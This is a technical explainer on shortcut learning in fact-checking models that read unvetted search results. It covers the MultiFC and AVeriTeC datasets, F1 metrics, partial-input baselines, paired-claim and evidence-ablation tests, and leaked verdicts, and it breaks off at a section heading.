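# Spurious shortcuts in fact-checking models that read unvetted search results

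## How a fact-checking model uses search results, and what counts as a shortcut

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims that politicians, journalists and social media users make. A professional may need hours or days to check a single claim by hand, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). In most automated systems, one component picks out claims worth checking, another retrieves evidence, and the last predicts a verdict. An evidence-based veracity classifier is a verdict component that receives both the claim and retrieved text. This text often comes straight from a web search engine and is unvetted evidence, meaning that nobody has checked its accuracy, source or relevance.

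A classifier can score well on unvetted evidence without determining whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. For example, if search results for false claims tend to be more emotional in tone than results for true ones, training can produce a classifier that responds to the tone. Such a cue is a shortcut, and ordinary testing will not reveal it because the test data usually contain the same cue.

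### From claim to verdict

In October 2018, FactCheck.org examined Donald Trump's statement that Mexico and Canada build cars from foreign parts and ship them to the United States untaxed, and gave it the verdict "distorts". *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) describes a large collection that includes this statement, and a system that processes it in what is still the standard way.

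The researchers submitted the text of each claim, word for word and without quotation marks, to Google's search interface and kept the ten highest-ranked results. For each result they saved the title, the rank, the address, a time stamp, the full page and the snippet, which is the short extract that a search engine shows with the title. Their classifier used only the snippets, because full pages are long and contain tables, PDF files, images and video, which are awkward to encode, and because a snippet already contains the part of the page closest to the query.

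*Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) represents a dataset as a list of triples (c, e, y), where c is the claim, e is the evidence (here, a list of ten snippets) and y is the label the classifier has to predict. For the car claim, c is Trump's sentence and y is "distorts".

One of their classifiers uses BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into a vector of numbers. BERT processes the claim together with each snippet in turn, which gives ten vectors h(c, e₁) to h(c, e₁₀). A further component learns how much weight each snippet should carry and adds the ten vectors up accordingly, giving a single evidence vector h(e). The system joins this to a vector for the claim alone, h(c), and a final layer converts the pair into a probability for every possible label:

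p = softmax(FC([h(c) ; h(e)]))

FC is an ordinary fully connected layer, and softmax makes the outputs positive and sum to one. The most probable label is the verdict. Training penalizes the system for giving the correct label y a low probability. The penalty depends only on that probability, not on whether the system had a good reason for its answer.

Language models have since taken over much of the encoder's work, but fact-checking systems still use snippets. The system in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence from a chatbot's long answer as a search query, then gives a language model the sentence and the top ten snippets. The model answers "support", "refute" or, when the given evidence cannot settle the claim, "not enough information" (NEI). The system checks complicated sentences more closely, running new searches for the parts that remain open. A prompt in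 *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) sets nearly the same task but includes an instruction to consider whether each link belongs to a trustworthy source, which leaves the vetting to the model.

Agents also run the search themselves. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write its own queries, open pages and decide when to stop, within a limit of 30 tool calls. Their environment blocks fact-checking sites and removes pages that are undated or newer than the claim. A second model summarises each opened page, but the agent still chooses which pages to open from a ranked list of snippets.

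### Support and truth

Whether the text in e supports the claim is easily confused with whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues observe that most systems assume a trusted source of information and define veracity as coherence with that source. They recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false", because many systems never assess the evidence itself.

A search result can support a false claim if the result itself is false. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) lists a claim, taken from a satirical article, that a terrorist in Barcelona was a cousin of Barack Obama. If a search returns that article, a model would be right to say that the text supports the claim but wrong to say that the claim is true.

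They also diverge when the text is accurate but incomplete. *Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim about mRNA vaccines that circulated on Arabic social media. The snippets lacked the relevant information about deaths after vaccination, so a reader with only the snippets would call the claim true, but the full document showed it to be false.

Sometimes the missing text does not exist anywhere. Glockner and colleagues discuss the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. Before a fact-checker took it up, no page stated that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines used squalene from sharks. Glockner and colleagues analysed 75 misinformation claims and found that fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with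 evidence that directly contradicted the claim. To refute 49, the fact-checkers had needed to know where the claimant got the idea.

The label y records a professional's judgement about the truth, based on their own research, while the evidence e is whatever the search engine returned. A careful reader of the uninformative search results for the shark claim should answer NEI, but the dataset labels the claim false, and training rewards the classifier for agreeing. When e does not justify y, the classifier can predict y only by finding something that happens to correlate with it.

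### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in machine learning as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For fact-checking, it is more useful to define a shortcut narrowly, as a cue that predicts the label in the data but does not bear on whether the claim is true, such as the tone of a snippet.

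Other cues are less clearly shortcuts. A source's reputation is a fair reason to trust a page more or less, but it doesn't show whether the page supports or contradicts the claim. A published verdict in a snippet is relevant to whether the claim is true, and a person would be sensible to consider it. Using it counts as a shortcut here because the classifier copies someone else's answer, and a new claim has no published verdict to copy.

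Hansen and colleagues offer a thought experiment. Suppose that searches for the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" return the same ten pages. A classifier that ignores the claim and uses only the pages must give both claims the same verdict, so it gets at least one wrong. On a test set made up entirely of such pairs, it could get no more than half the verdicts right, however good the pages were.

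Real searches for the two claims may not return the same pages. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) conjectures that Google checks claims internally and favors consistent documents over conflicting ones. If the flat-earth query did return different pages, a classifier could use that difference to tell the two claims apart without reading either. Experiments that withhold the claim suggest that such signals are strong. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on them could change whenever the search company changed its ranking.

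A model that uses the claim can still be relying on a shortcut, because the claim itself may contain cues to the verdict. Augenstein and colleagues obtained perfect scores on five of the 26 websites in MultiFC. They found that the wording of the claim often revealed the verdict.

### Why search results invite shortcuts

The most basic reason is that the search results are usually unvetted. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a survey, noted that automated approaches rarely considered the trustworthiness of their sources. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from such tools, still found no explainable system that weighed the quality of evidence as they do. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) points out that human fact-checkers reason about where their evidence comes from and pass that reasoning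 on to readers. A classifier, by contrast, gets ten extracts in a uniform format. In MultiFC, the most common origins include Wikipedia (4.4 per cent of results), the fact-checking site Snopes (4.0), the *New York Times* (2.5), YouTube (1.7) and Pinterest (1.2). Some builders filter the results. Hu's group, for example, removed those from a list of known misinformation sites, but kept results from sites that weren't on the list.

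The first page of results is also noisy. Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, searched for the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear. The results looked reputable but had almost nothing to do with whether the claim was true. More careful querying helps only partly. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, searched with the claim and with questions that a language model had generated about it, then checked 20 examples by hand. The results contained useful evidence in nine. With questions written by human annotators, the figure would have been 16. Much of the noise therefore comes from poor queries and could be reduced.

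Finally, snippets drop context. Hu and colleagues had annotators judge whether the evidence for 100 claims from a multilingual dataset was sufficient, meaning that a careful reader could justify the verdict from it. They judged snippets sufficient in 46 per cent of cases and full documents in 82 per cent. These annotators knew the correct label, which may have inflated both figures. Other annotators, who had to work out the label themselves, were right 40 per cent of the time with snippets and 71 per cent with documents. However, the annotators marked 78 per cent of the documents as not directly related to the claim, compared with 37 per cent of the snippets.

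Curated evidence avoids most of this. The best-known example is FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. They also marked the sentences that support or refute each claim, so the evidence is relevant and sufficient by construction. One FEVER claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, and a sentence identifying the network as Spanish-language refutes it. Curated evidence can still be disputed. The European fact-checkers in *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022) never used Wikipedia as a credible source for verification. FEVER's claims are also artificial, so a classifier's success on the Telemundo claim is little evidence that it can handle the one about sharks.

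### MultiFC and AVeriTeC

Most findings on shortcuts come from two datasets of real claims. One of them, MultiFC, contains 34,918 claims from 26 English-language fact-checking websites, each with up to ten search results. *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking* (2023) reports a total of 319,721 documents, about nine per claim. No annotator checked whether the search results justify the claims' labels. The searches took place after the fact-checks were published, so some of the results contain or repeat their verdicts.

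Each website in MultiFC keeps its own set of between two and 27 labels, including odd ones such as "grass roots movement!". Later researchers simplify these labels in different ways. Hansen's group used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, and dropped labels unrelated to veracity, which left six for PolitiFact and five for Snopes. They also removed the claim's own website from the evidence. Kelk and colleagues merged the labels into three. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* kept "true" as one label and treated everything else as refuted. Two scores reported on MultiFC may therefore come from quite different tasks.

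AVeriTeC is smaller and much more carefully made. It has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, split into 3,068 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own. Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool that was meant to show only pages older than the claim. A third reached a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and a claim that failed again was discarded. This process produced gold evidence, which is evidence that human annotators selected as the basis for the verdict. The Internet Archive holds copies of the pages. The labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" (the dataset's name for NEI) and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last also covers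 claims that are technically true but leave out something important.

The dataset's safeguards still have gaps. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their date limit approximate, because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and they estimate that 6 per cent of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites. They flagged common sources of misinformation but didn't ban them, and 85 answers rely on a flagged source. At test time, a system has to find its own evidence, either on the open web or, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes, in a collection of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim. It can therefore still read bad pages, even though the dataset includes gold evidence.

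AVeriTeC's original score gives credit for a verdict only if the system's questions and answers are similar enough to the gold ones. The recommended threshold is 0.25 on a word-matching scale. This is a sensible way to guard against lucky guesses, but the threshold is harsh. When two sets of human annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their questions and answers matched at only 0.22 on average.

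### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

Most papers in this area report two summary scores. Both build on the F1 score of a single label, which combines precision (of the claims that received this label, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the claims that deserved it, the share that received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 is a single score computed from the pooled counts for all labels. When every claim has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right.

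If a program answers "false" to every one of 100 claims, of which 80 are false and 20 are true, it is right 80 times, so its micro-F1 is 0.80. For the label "false", its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For "true", its F1 is 0 because it never gives that answer. Macro-F1, the average of these two F1 scores, is 0.44.

Real datasets are lopsided enough for this to matter, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look wrong. In the Snopes data that Hansen's group used, 64.3 per cent of the claims are false and the rest fall under four other labels. Always answering "false" would give a micro-F1 (here equal to accuracy) of 0.64 and a macro-F1 of about 0.16. Their BERT classifier, given both claim and evidence, scored 0.556 and 0.313, so its accuracy was lower than that of the constant answer but its macro-F1 was about twice as high. On the AVeriTeC test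 set, where 62 per cent of the claims are refuted, always answering "refuted" would score 0.62 and 0.19.

A macro-F1 far below micro-F1 or accuracy can show that a classifier does well on only a few labels. On the Snopes part of MultiFC, which has twelve labels, Augenstein's group report a micro-F1 of 0.551 and a macro-F1 of 0.097. The twelve F1 scores must add up to less than 1.2, so the classifier perhaps did well on one or two labels and scored near zero on most of the others. OpenFC's scores are much closer together, averaging 70.39 per cent accuracy and 63.30 per cent macro-F1 over six benchmarks.

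A model with a good macro-F1 can't be giving the same label every time, but it may still be using a shortcut, because a cue such as tone or a copied verdict can point to the rare labels as well as to the common one.

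## Withhold the claim, then the evidence

A classifier that is given only the search results can't determine whether a claim is true, because the claim isn't in its input. If it still predicts the verdict well, something in the search results correlates with the label. The easiest way to look for shortcuts is therefore to train one version of the classifier without the claim and another without the evidence. This needs no new annotation and takes less than a minute with a simple model.

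### Training the classifier three times

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives the general procedure in four steps: choose the part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test set. Someone building a fact-checker does this once with only the claims and once with only the evidence, then trains the ordinary model on both together.

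All three versions need the same architecture, the same split into training, validation and test claims, and the same amount of tuning. Each should be tuned separately, since settings that suit ten snippets may not suit a single sentence. Training each version from several random starting points also helps, because the differences between versions can be small. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, used five starting points in their main experiments. The final baseline is a program that always gives the most common label.

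The withheld text must not reach any part of the network. In the BERT classifier that Hansen and colleagues used, each snippet vector h(c, eⱼ) contains information from the claim, so deleting the separate claim vector h(c) would not have been enough. For the evidence-only version, they encoded the snippets without the claim.

If a classifier has learned to compare the claim with the evidence, the version given both texts should outperform the versions given only one. Hansen and colleagues tested this.

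### The PolitiFact and Snopes results

They used 70 per cent of their PolitiFact and Snopes claims for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for testing, with the same mix of labels in each part. The simplest of their three classifiers was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and here used only word counts. The others were an LSTM, a network that processes words in order, and BERT. For each classifier, they kept the settings with the best average of micro-F1 and macro-F1 on the tuning claims.

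The scores below are for training and test claims from the same website. The first row is calculated from the share of the most common label.

| Classifier | Input | PolitiFact micro-F1 | PolitiFact macro-F1 | Snopes micro-F1 | Snopes macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | none | 0.198 | 0.055 | 0.643 | 0.157 |
| Random forest | claim | 0.254 | 0.255 | 0.473 | 0.231 |
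| Random forest | evidence | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Random forest | both | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.550 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | claim | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.408 | 0.243 |
| LSTM | evidence | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.495 | 0.253 |
| LSTM | both | 0.288 | 0.294 | 0.529 | 0.253 |
| BERT | claim | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.533 | 0.312 |
| BERT | evidence | 0.351 | 0.359 | 0.531 | 0.321 |
| BERT | both | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.556 | 0.313 |

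On PolitiFact, BERT did best with the evidence alone, reaching a macro-F1 of 0.359, compared with 0.292 with both texts and 0.282 with the claim alone. For the random forest and the LSTM, adding the claim to the evidence changed macro-F1 by at most 0.005. All of these scores are well above the scores from always giving the same answer, so the snippets contain a cue to the verdict. The cue may be a copy of the verdict on another website, because the researchers removed only the site that published the fact-check.

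BERT's fall from 0.359 to 0.292 suggests that the claim did real harm, but the harm was mostly limited to telling neighbouring labels apart. Hansen and colleagues also report accuracy after merging PolitiFact's six labels into false, half-true and true. Weighting those figures by the size of each group gives BERT about 53 per cent with evidence only, the same with both texts, and about 50 per cent with the claim only. None of these scores is far above the 47 per cent that a program would get by always answering "false".

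The Snopes results are weaker evidence, because always answering "false" would beat every classifier in the table on micro-F1. The tuning rule also rewarded macro-F1, so tuning may have lowered the classifiers' overall accuracy in exchange for better results on the rare labels. They do beat the constant answer on macro-F1, but the three BERT versions are within 0.009 of one another. Fewer than 30 of the roughly 1,000 test claims are "mostly true", yet that label's F1 score counts for a fifth of the macro-F1, so a gap of 0.009 could easily be chance.

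The researchers also tested each classifier on the website it had not seen in training, after merging PolitiFact's "pants on fire!" with "false" so that the labels matched. A cue that depends on the habits of one website should be less useful on the other. BERT again had its best macro-F1 with evidence only, scoring 0.224 when moved from Snopes to PolitiFact and 0.286 in the other direction. Across the three classifiers and two directions, the version given both claim and evidence had the lowest macro-F1 in five of six comparisons, so any gain from combining the two did not transfer. None of the classifiers transferred well, though. The best micro-F1 after transfer was 0.273 on PolitiFact and 0.597 on Snopes, below the scores of about 0.30 and 0.64 from always answering "false".

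An earlier result pointed to the same problem. In an appendix, Thorne and Vlachos report that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached 46.02 per cent accuracy on MultiFC with the claim alone and 44.83 per cent with a second text added. On FEVER, where annotators had chosen the evidence, adding it raised accuracy from 61.50 to 88.93 per cent. The same architecture can therefore use evidence well when the evidence settles the claim.

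### Removing snippets by rank

Hansen and colleagues examined how much the full version relies on its snippets by removing them one at a time, from either the top or the bottom of Google's ranking, until none remained. Comparing separately trained versions does not measure this reliance.

When given both the claim and the snippets, the random forest and the LSTM lost macro-F1 rapidly as snippets were removed, while BERT lost very little. Removing the top results reduced performance more than removing the bottom ones for all the classifiers, so Google's ranking is somewhat related to how useful a snippet is for predicting the verdict. The top snippets aren't necessarily better evidence, since copied verdicts or a tone that gives away the verdict might also be more common near the top.

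The paper's main conclusion, that models given both the claim and the evidence exploit a signal in the evidence, fits the random forest and the LSTM but fits BERT less well. With both texts, BERT hardly needed the snippets, and its PolitiFact score was close to that of the claim-only version. It seems to have relied mainly on the wording of the claim and made little use of the cue that the evidence-only version found. Relying on the claim's wording is also a shortcut, but cleaning up the search results would do little to fix it.

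Hansen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the classifiers for each number of snippets. If they didn't, some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar input, since a classifier trained on ten snippets may handle two badly whatever they contain.

### What the comparison leaves open

An evidence-only classifier is a different model from the one the builder means to use. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the classifier's score reflects the dataset, and that the full model may or may not have learned the same cue.

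A model that can answer from part of its input does not necessarily ignore the rest, as an experiment on a related task shows. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The standard dataset, SNLI, contains a lot of wording that gives away the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that RoBERTa scored 70 per cent on it with part of the input missing and 91 per cent with all of it. They then took examples that a simple or partial-input model had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied on the unedited sentence would keep its old answer and be wrong.

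The full RoBERTa model usually changed its answer correctly. On the 300 edited SNLI examples, its accuracy was between 76 and 90 per cent for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42 per cent when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows". On another 300 examples from a related dataset, its accuracy was about 75 per cent. So a model can learn from data full of shortcuts and still use the context. This is less reassuring for fact-checking with search results, because ten snippets, unlike an SNLI premise, often lack the information needed to answer, so a classifier gains less from using them.

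An evidence-only classifier may also receive information about the claim, because the claim was the search query and the snippets are likely to repeat it. A news story about Trump's car claim, for instance, might quote his sentence and then explain the tariff rules. A classifier given this story would have both the claim and the evidence against it, so reaching the correct verdict would not be a shortcut. Masking the claim's words in the snippets would reduce the problem, but would also remove some words needed to understand the evidence.

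The version with both texts can also score poorly because it trained badly. BERT with both texts received everything the evidence-only version did, so it could have matched that version's score of 0.359 by learning to disregard the claim, but it scored 0.292. The researchers tried three learning rates for BERT and report one score per setting. More tuning or more random starts might have closed the gap. The random forest, by contrast, pools the word counts of the claim and the snippets, so it has no record of which text a word came from and can't compare the two.

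Even a clear gain from adding the claim would not prove that the classifier reasons. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis of SNLI examples, so that neither word alone predicted the label but the two together determined it. A model given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding either, and a test using only one of the sentences would not reveal the shortcut.

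They also found a natural case. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent on SNLI. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6 per cent, solving 15 per cent of the examples that had been too hard before. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added word was "camera". People smile at cameras in the training data, so the model answered "contradiction" without seeing the rest of the premise.

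Search results offer similar cues. For example, snippets for false claims might tend to repeat the claim word for word, because the rumour spread by copying, while snippets for true claims tend to paraphrase it. A classifier could then identify false claims by counting shared words. It would need both texts, so the usual comparison would show a clear gain from adding the claim.

To find out what a trained classifier relies on, one has to change its input without retraining it. Elazar and colleagues do this by swapping in the corresponding text from another randomly chosen example. They consider blanking out the evidence a poor alternative, because a model that has never seen an empty field may react to the emptiness. In a fact-checker with an NEI label, swapping would mean pairing the claim with another claim's search results. Any "supported" or "refuted" verdict should then change to NEI,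 and the score is the share that do. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples from each of ten datasets by hand and found that the answer should have changed in 92 to 100 per cent of them.

Their results depended heavily on the dataset, and some models trained on data with strong cues did not rely on them. GPT-3 became more accurate but less responsive to the swapped text as the researchers added more worked examples to its prompt. The swap doesn't suit classifiers that offer only degrees of truth, such as the PolitiFact and Snopes ones, because they have no neutral label.

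### Opposite claims with the same evidence

A stricter test keeps the evidence fixed and replaces the claim with its opposite, as in the round-earth and flat-earth example. If the only labels are "true" and "false", a classifier that ignores the claim scores exactly 50 per cent, however informative the tone, sources or copied verdicts are.

Another useful measure is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. A classifier that ignores the claim scores zero on this measure, while one that tosses a coin for each claim scores 25 per cent.

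Hansen and colleagues did not build a test set from their example, but Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already built one for FEVER that varies both the claim and the evidence, in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They started, for example, with the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence confirming it. They then wrote a claim that he is an American actor and a sentence confirming that. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. Every claim and every sentence appears once with each label, so neither gives any clue to the label on its own.

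This method turned 239 original examples into 956. Two people who checked 285 of them agreed with the intended labels 94 per cent of the time. Three classifiers trained on FEVER scored between 80.8 and 86.2 per cent on the ordinary development data, but between 55.9 and 58.7 per cent on the newly written pairs, not far above what they could have achieved by ignoring either the claim or the evidence. VitaminC is a larger dataset that also pairs claims with contrasting evidence. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), a claim-only classifier scored 50 per cent on the part built from real Wikipedia edits, the same as always answering "supported".

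Paired data can introduce their own shortcut if a system sees both halves. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each claim from a scientific paper came with its original table or figure and with an altered version that no longer supported it. The best systems got 98.1 per cent of the pairs right, but the top six all used the pairing, usually by giving opposite labels to the two versions. The best system that judged each version separately got 73.8 per cent of the pairs right, although its accuracy on single items was 86.5 per cent. When the two leading teams removed the pairing information on the development data, their scores fell from 95.7 to 74.4 per cent and from 94.3 to 82.7 per cent. A deployed fact-checker never has the other half of a pair to compare with, so the two halves should go through the system separately.

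When such a test is built from search results, the snippets have to settle the original claim. If they don't, they won't settle its opposite either, and the right answer to both is NEI. The test also has to reuse the saved snippets, since a new search for the opposite claim could return different pages and bring back the cue that the test is meant to remove. Because the saved snippets came from a search for the original claim, they will tend to share more words with it than with its opposite. If most of the originals are false, a classifier can do well by answering "false" whenever the overlap is high. Starting with equal numbers of true and false originals prevents this.

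### Language models that already know the answer

The three-way comparison means something different for a large language model, because the builder usually can't train a fresh copy for each condition. The same model has to answer with and without the evidence, and it may have learned the answer before the test began. For this reason, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) starts with a run without evidence, and it reports that the models could settle many claims from memory.

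Models can score high without evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On AVeriTeC claims, GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 without retrieval. A much smaller model, Phi-4-mini, scored 53.0 without retrieval and 72.0 with it, using the same basic method. If a fact-checker used GPT-4.1 to give verdicts, a good score on these claims would therefore be weak evidence that the model had read the search results.

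A high claim-only score points to giveaway wording if the model is a trained classifier, but a language model's score might equally come from general knowledge or from having read the fact-check during training. General knowledge bears on whether a claim is true, so it isn't a shortcut in the same sense as tone, but it doesn't help with a claim about last week's events. A test set of claims newer than the model's training data would separate these causes better than any prompt can.

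The wording of the prompts also matters. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) prompts the model for a verdict "based solely on your internal knowledge" when no evidence is given. When evidence is given, the prompt tells the model to use both the information provided and its internal knowledge. That is reasonable for getting the right verdict, but to find out whether the evidence justifies the verdict, researchers should tell the model to use the evidence alone and then check that it does.

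Withholding the claim is harder to do with a language model. Given ten snippets and asked to judge an undisclosed claim, the model would probably try to infer the claim first, and it may well succeed because the snippets often repeat it. The paired test avoids this problem by giving the model a complete task each time, but the model can still answer from memory. A model that has learned that the earth is round will get both halves of a pair about the earth's shape right without using the snippets.

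### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that addresses memory more directly. The model receives a claim and a numbered set of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again. They repeat this four times, each time deleting whatever the model cites. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to NEI as soon as the relevant sentences are gone.

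All the claims in the test are ones that the full evidence supports or refutes. If a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the sentences and aᵣ its accuracy after r rounds of deletion, still measured against the original labels, a good model should start high and then fall to zero. Three scores describe the fall:

- Immediate sensitivity, IS = 1 − a₁/a₀, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion.
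- End-state retention, ER = 1 − a₄/a₀, is the share that has disappeared by the end. The name is misleading, since a high value means that the model retained little.
- Ideal offset, IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4, is one minus the average accuracy over the four rounds.

On all three, 100 per cent is ideal. For their main comparison, Deng and colleagues used four existing language models. The table gives the results on FEVER for these four and for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained further on the same dataset:

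| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard training | 96.18 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training with deletions | 95.66 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

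GPT-4o-mini kept 45 per cent of its original accuracy after the sentences it had cited were removed, and 22 per cent after four rounds of removal. Models switched between "support" and "refute" in no more than 3 per cent of cases on any dataset, so the falls in accuracy reflect a move to NEI. None of the four existing models was among the strongest available in 2026, and the figures may not hold for stronger models.

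The researchers' results support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, which is that existing models rely more on what they have memorised than on the evidence. On the three other datasets, of scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B had each lost over 96 per cent of their accuracy by the fourth round. Smaller models kept more of theirs. Llama had lost about 93 per cent on the scientific and COVID-19 claims and 73 per cent on the climate claims. Qwen-2.5-7B, which the researchers tested separately, had lost 97 per cent on the scientific claims, 93 per cent on the COVID-19 claims and 82 per cent on the climate claims. Memory may play a larger part on FEVER, because its claims come from Wikipedia, which language models are usually trained on.

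Performance may also fall slowly because a model that cites only some of the relevant sentences can still use the others in the next round. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini cited 70 per cent of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and Llama cited 69 per cent. Some of what looks like memory after the first deletion is therefore probably the model reading the evidence that remains. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators also missed some useful sentences.

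For further support, they compared the models' most active neurons with and without evidence and found that 73.3 per cent were the same in both conditions. They interpret the rest as a sign of separate, memory-based processing. But the two conditions also differ in instructions and text length, which could activate different neurons even if the model reaches its verdict in the same way.

The most striking result in the table is for standard training. Llama's accuracy rose from 83 to 96 per cent after training on FEVER claims with their evidence, but it kept 89 per cent of that accuracy when the sentences it cited were removed. Evidence it failed to cite can't explain this, because it had cited 85 per cent of the marked evidence. One reason may be that its training included no NEI examples, so it had no chance to learn that answer. Its success without the evidence doesn't have to come from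 memory, since Thorne and Vlachos got 79 per cent on the same two-label task using only the wording of the claims. Deleting evidence can show that a verdict doesn't depend on it, but can't identify what the model used instead.

The other trained version saw each claim twice in training, once with all the sentences and the correct verdict, and once without the marked evidence and with NEI as the answer. Before training, three language models voted on which further sentences counted as evidence, so that fewer would be missed when the evidence was removed. The model lost almost all its accuracy after one deletion on FEVER, and more than 92 per cent of it on the three datasets it had not trained on. A large drop was to be expected, since the training task was almost exactly what the test measures. The drop on the other datasets is more impressive. On the climate claims, however, accuracy with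 all the evidence was 74.86 per cent, compared with 84.45 after standard training. The test also left out claims that were NEI from the start, so it doesn't show how well the model recognises evidence that is on topic but insufficient.

Scores will probably fall more slowly when this test is applied to web search, because ten snippets about the same rumour often repeat one another, and a model that cites one can find the same statement in the next. Deleting near-copies along with each cited snippet would make the result easier to interpret. The test also takes five runs per claim instead of one, and Deng and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis, not for routine large-scale evaluation.

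## Find verdicts copied from existing fact-checks

The cue that Hansen and colleagues found in the search results for PolitiFact claims may be leaked evidence, which is text that includes the verdict of an existing fact-check. A builder can look for leaked evidence with a simple text search, then test whether the classifier depends on it, with no retraining needed.

### How a verdict gets back into the evidence

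Removing a claim's own fact-check from the search results can leave the verdict behind, because other fact-checkers may have covered the same rumour. For a claim in MultiFC that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, one snippet comes from another fact-checking site, Truth or Fiction, and calls the story a hoax. Other websites also repeat fact-checkers' verdicts. For a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the results include a Pinterest page that attributes the story to "fake news reports".

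Search engines readily return existing fact-checks. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) compares the sources that PolitiFact cites with Bing's results for the same claims. PolitiFact's site ranked second among the websites in Bing's results, behind the *New York Times*.

Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for realistic evidence. It must be sufficient, and it must be unleaked, meaning that it contains nothing that first appeared after someone had verified the claim. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, six used artificial or paraphrased false claims, and the ten with real misinformation all failed at least one requirement.

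LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop take their evidence from the fact-check, so it is sufficient but leaked. UKP-Snopes avoids the leak by using the documents the fact-checker relied on, but these often make little sense without the fact-checker's explanation, and annotators found that 45.5 per cent of the snippets took no position on the claim. MultiFC's evidence is both insufficient and leaked.

Meeting both at once is hard. A fact-check may be the first page to refute a false claim, as with the shark claim, so removing the leaked evidence can leave nothing to refute the claim with.

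### Search the snippets for known sites and phrases

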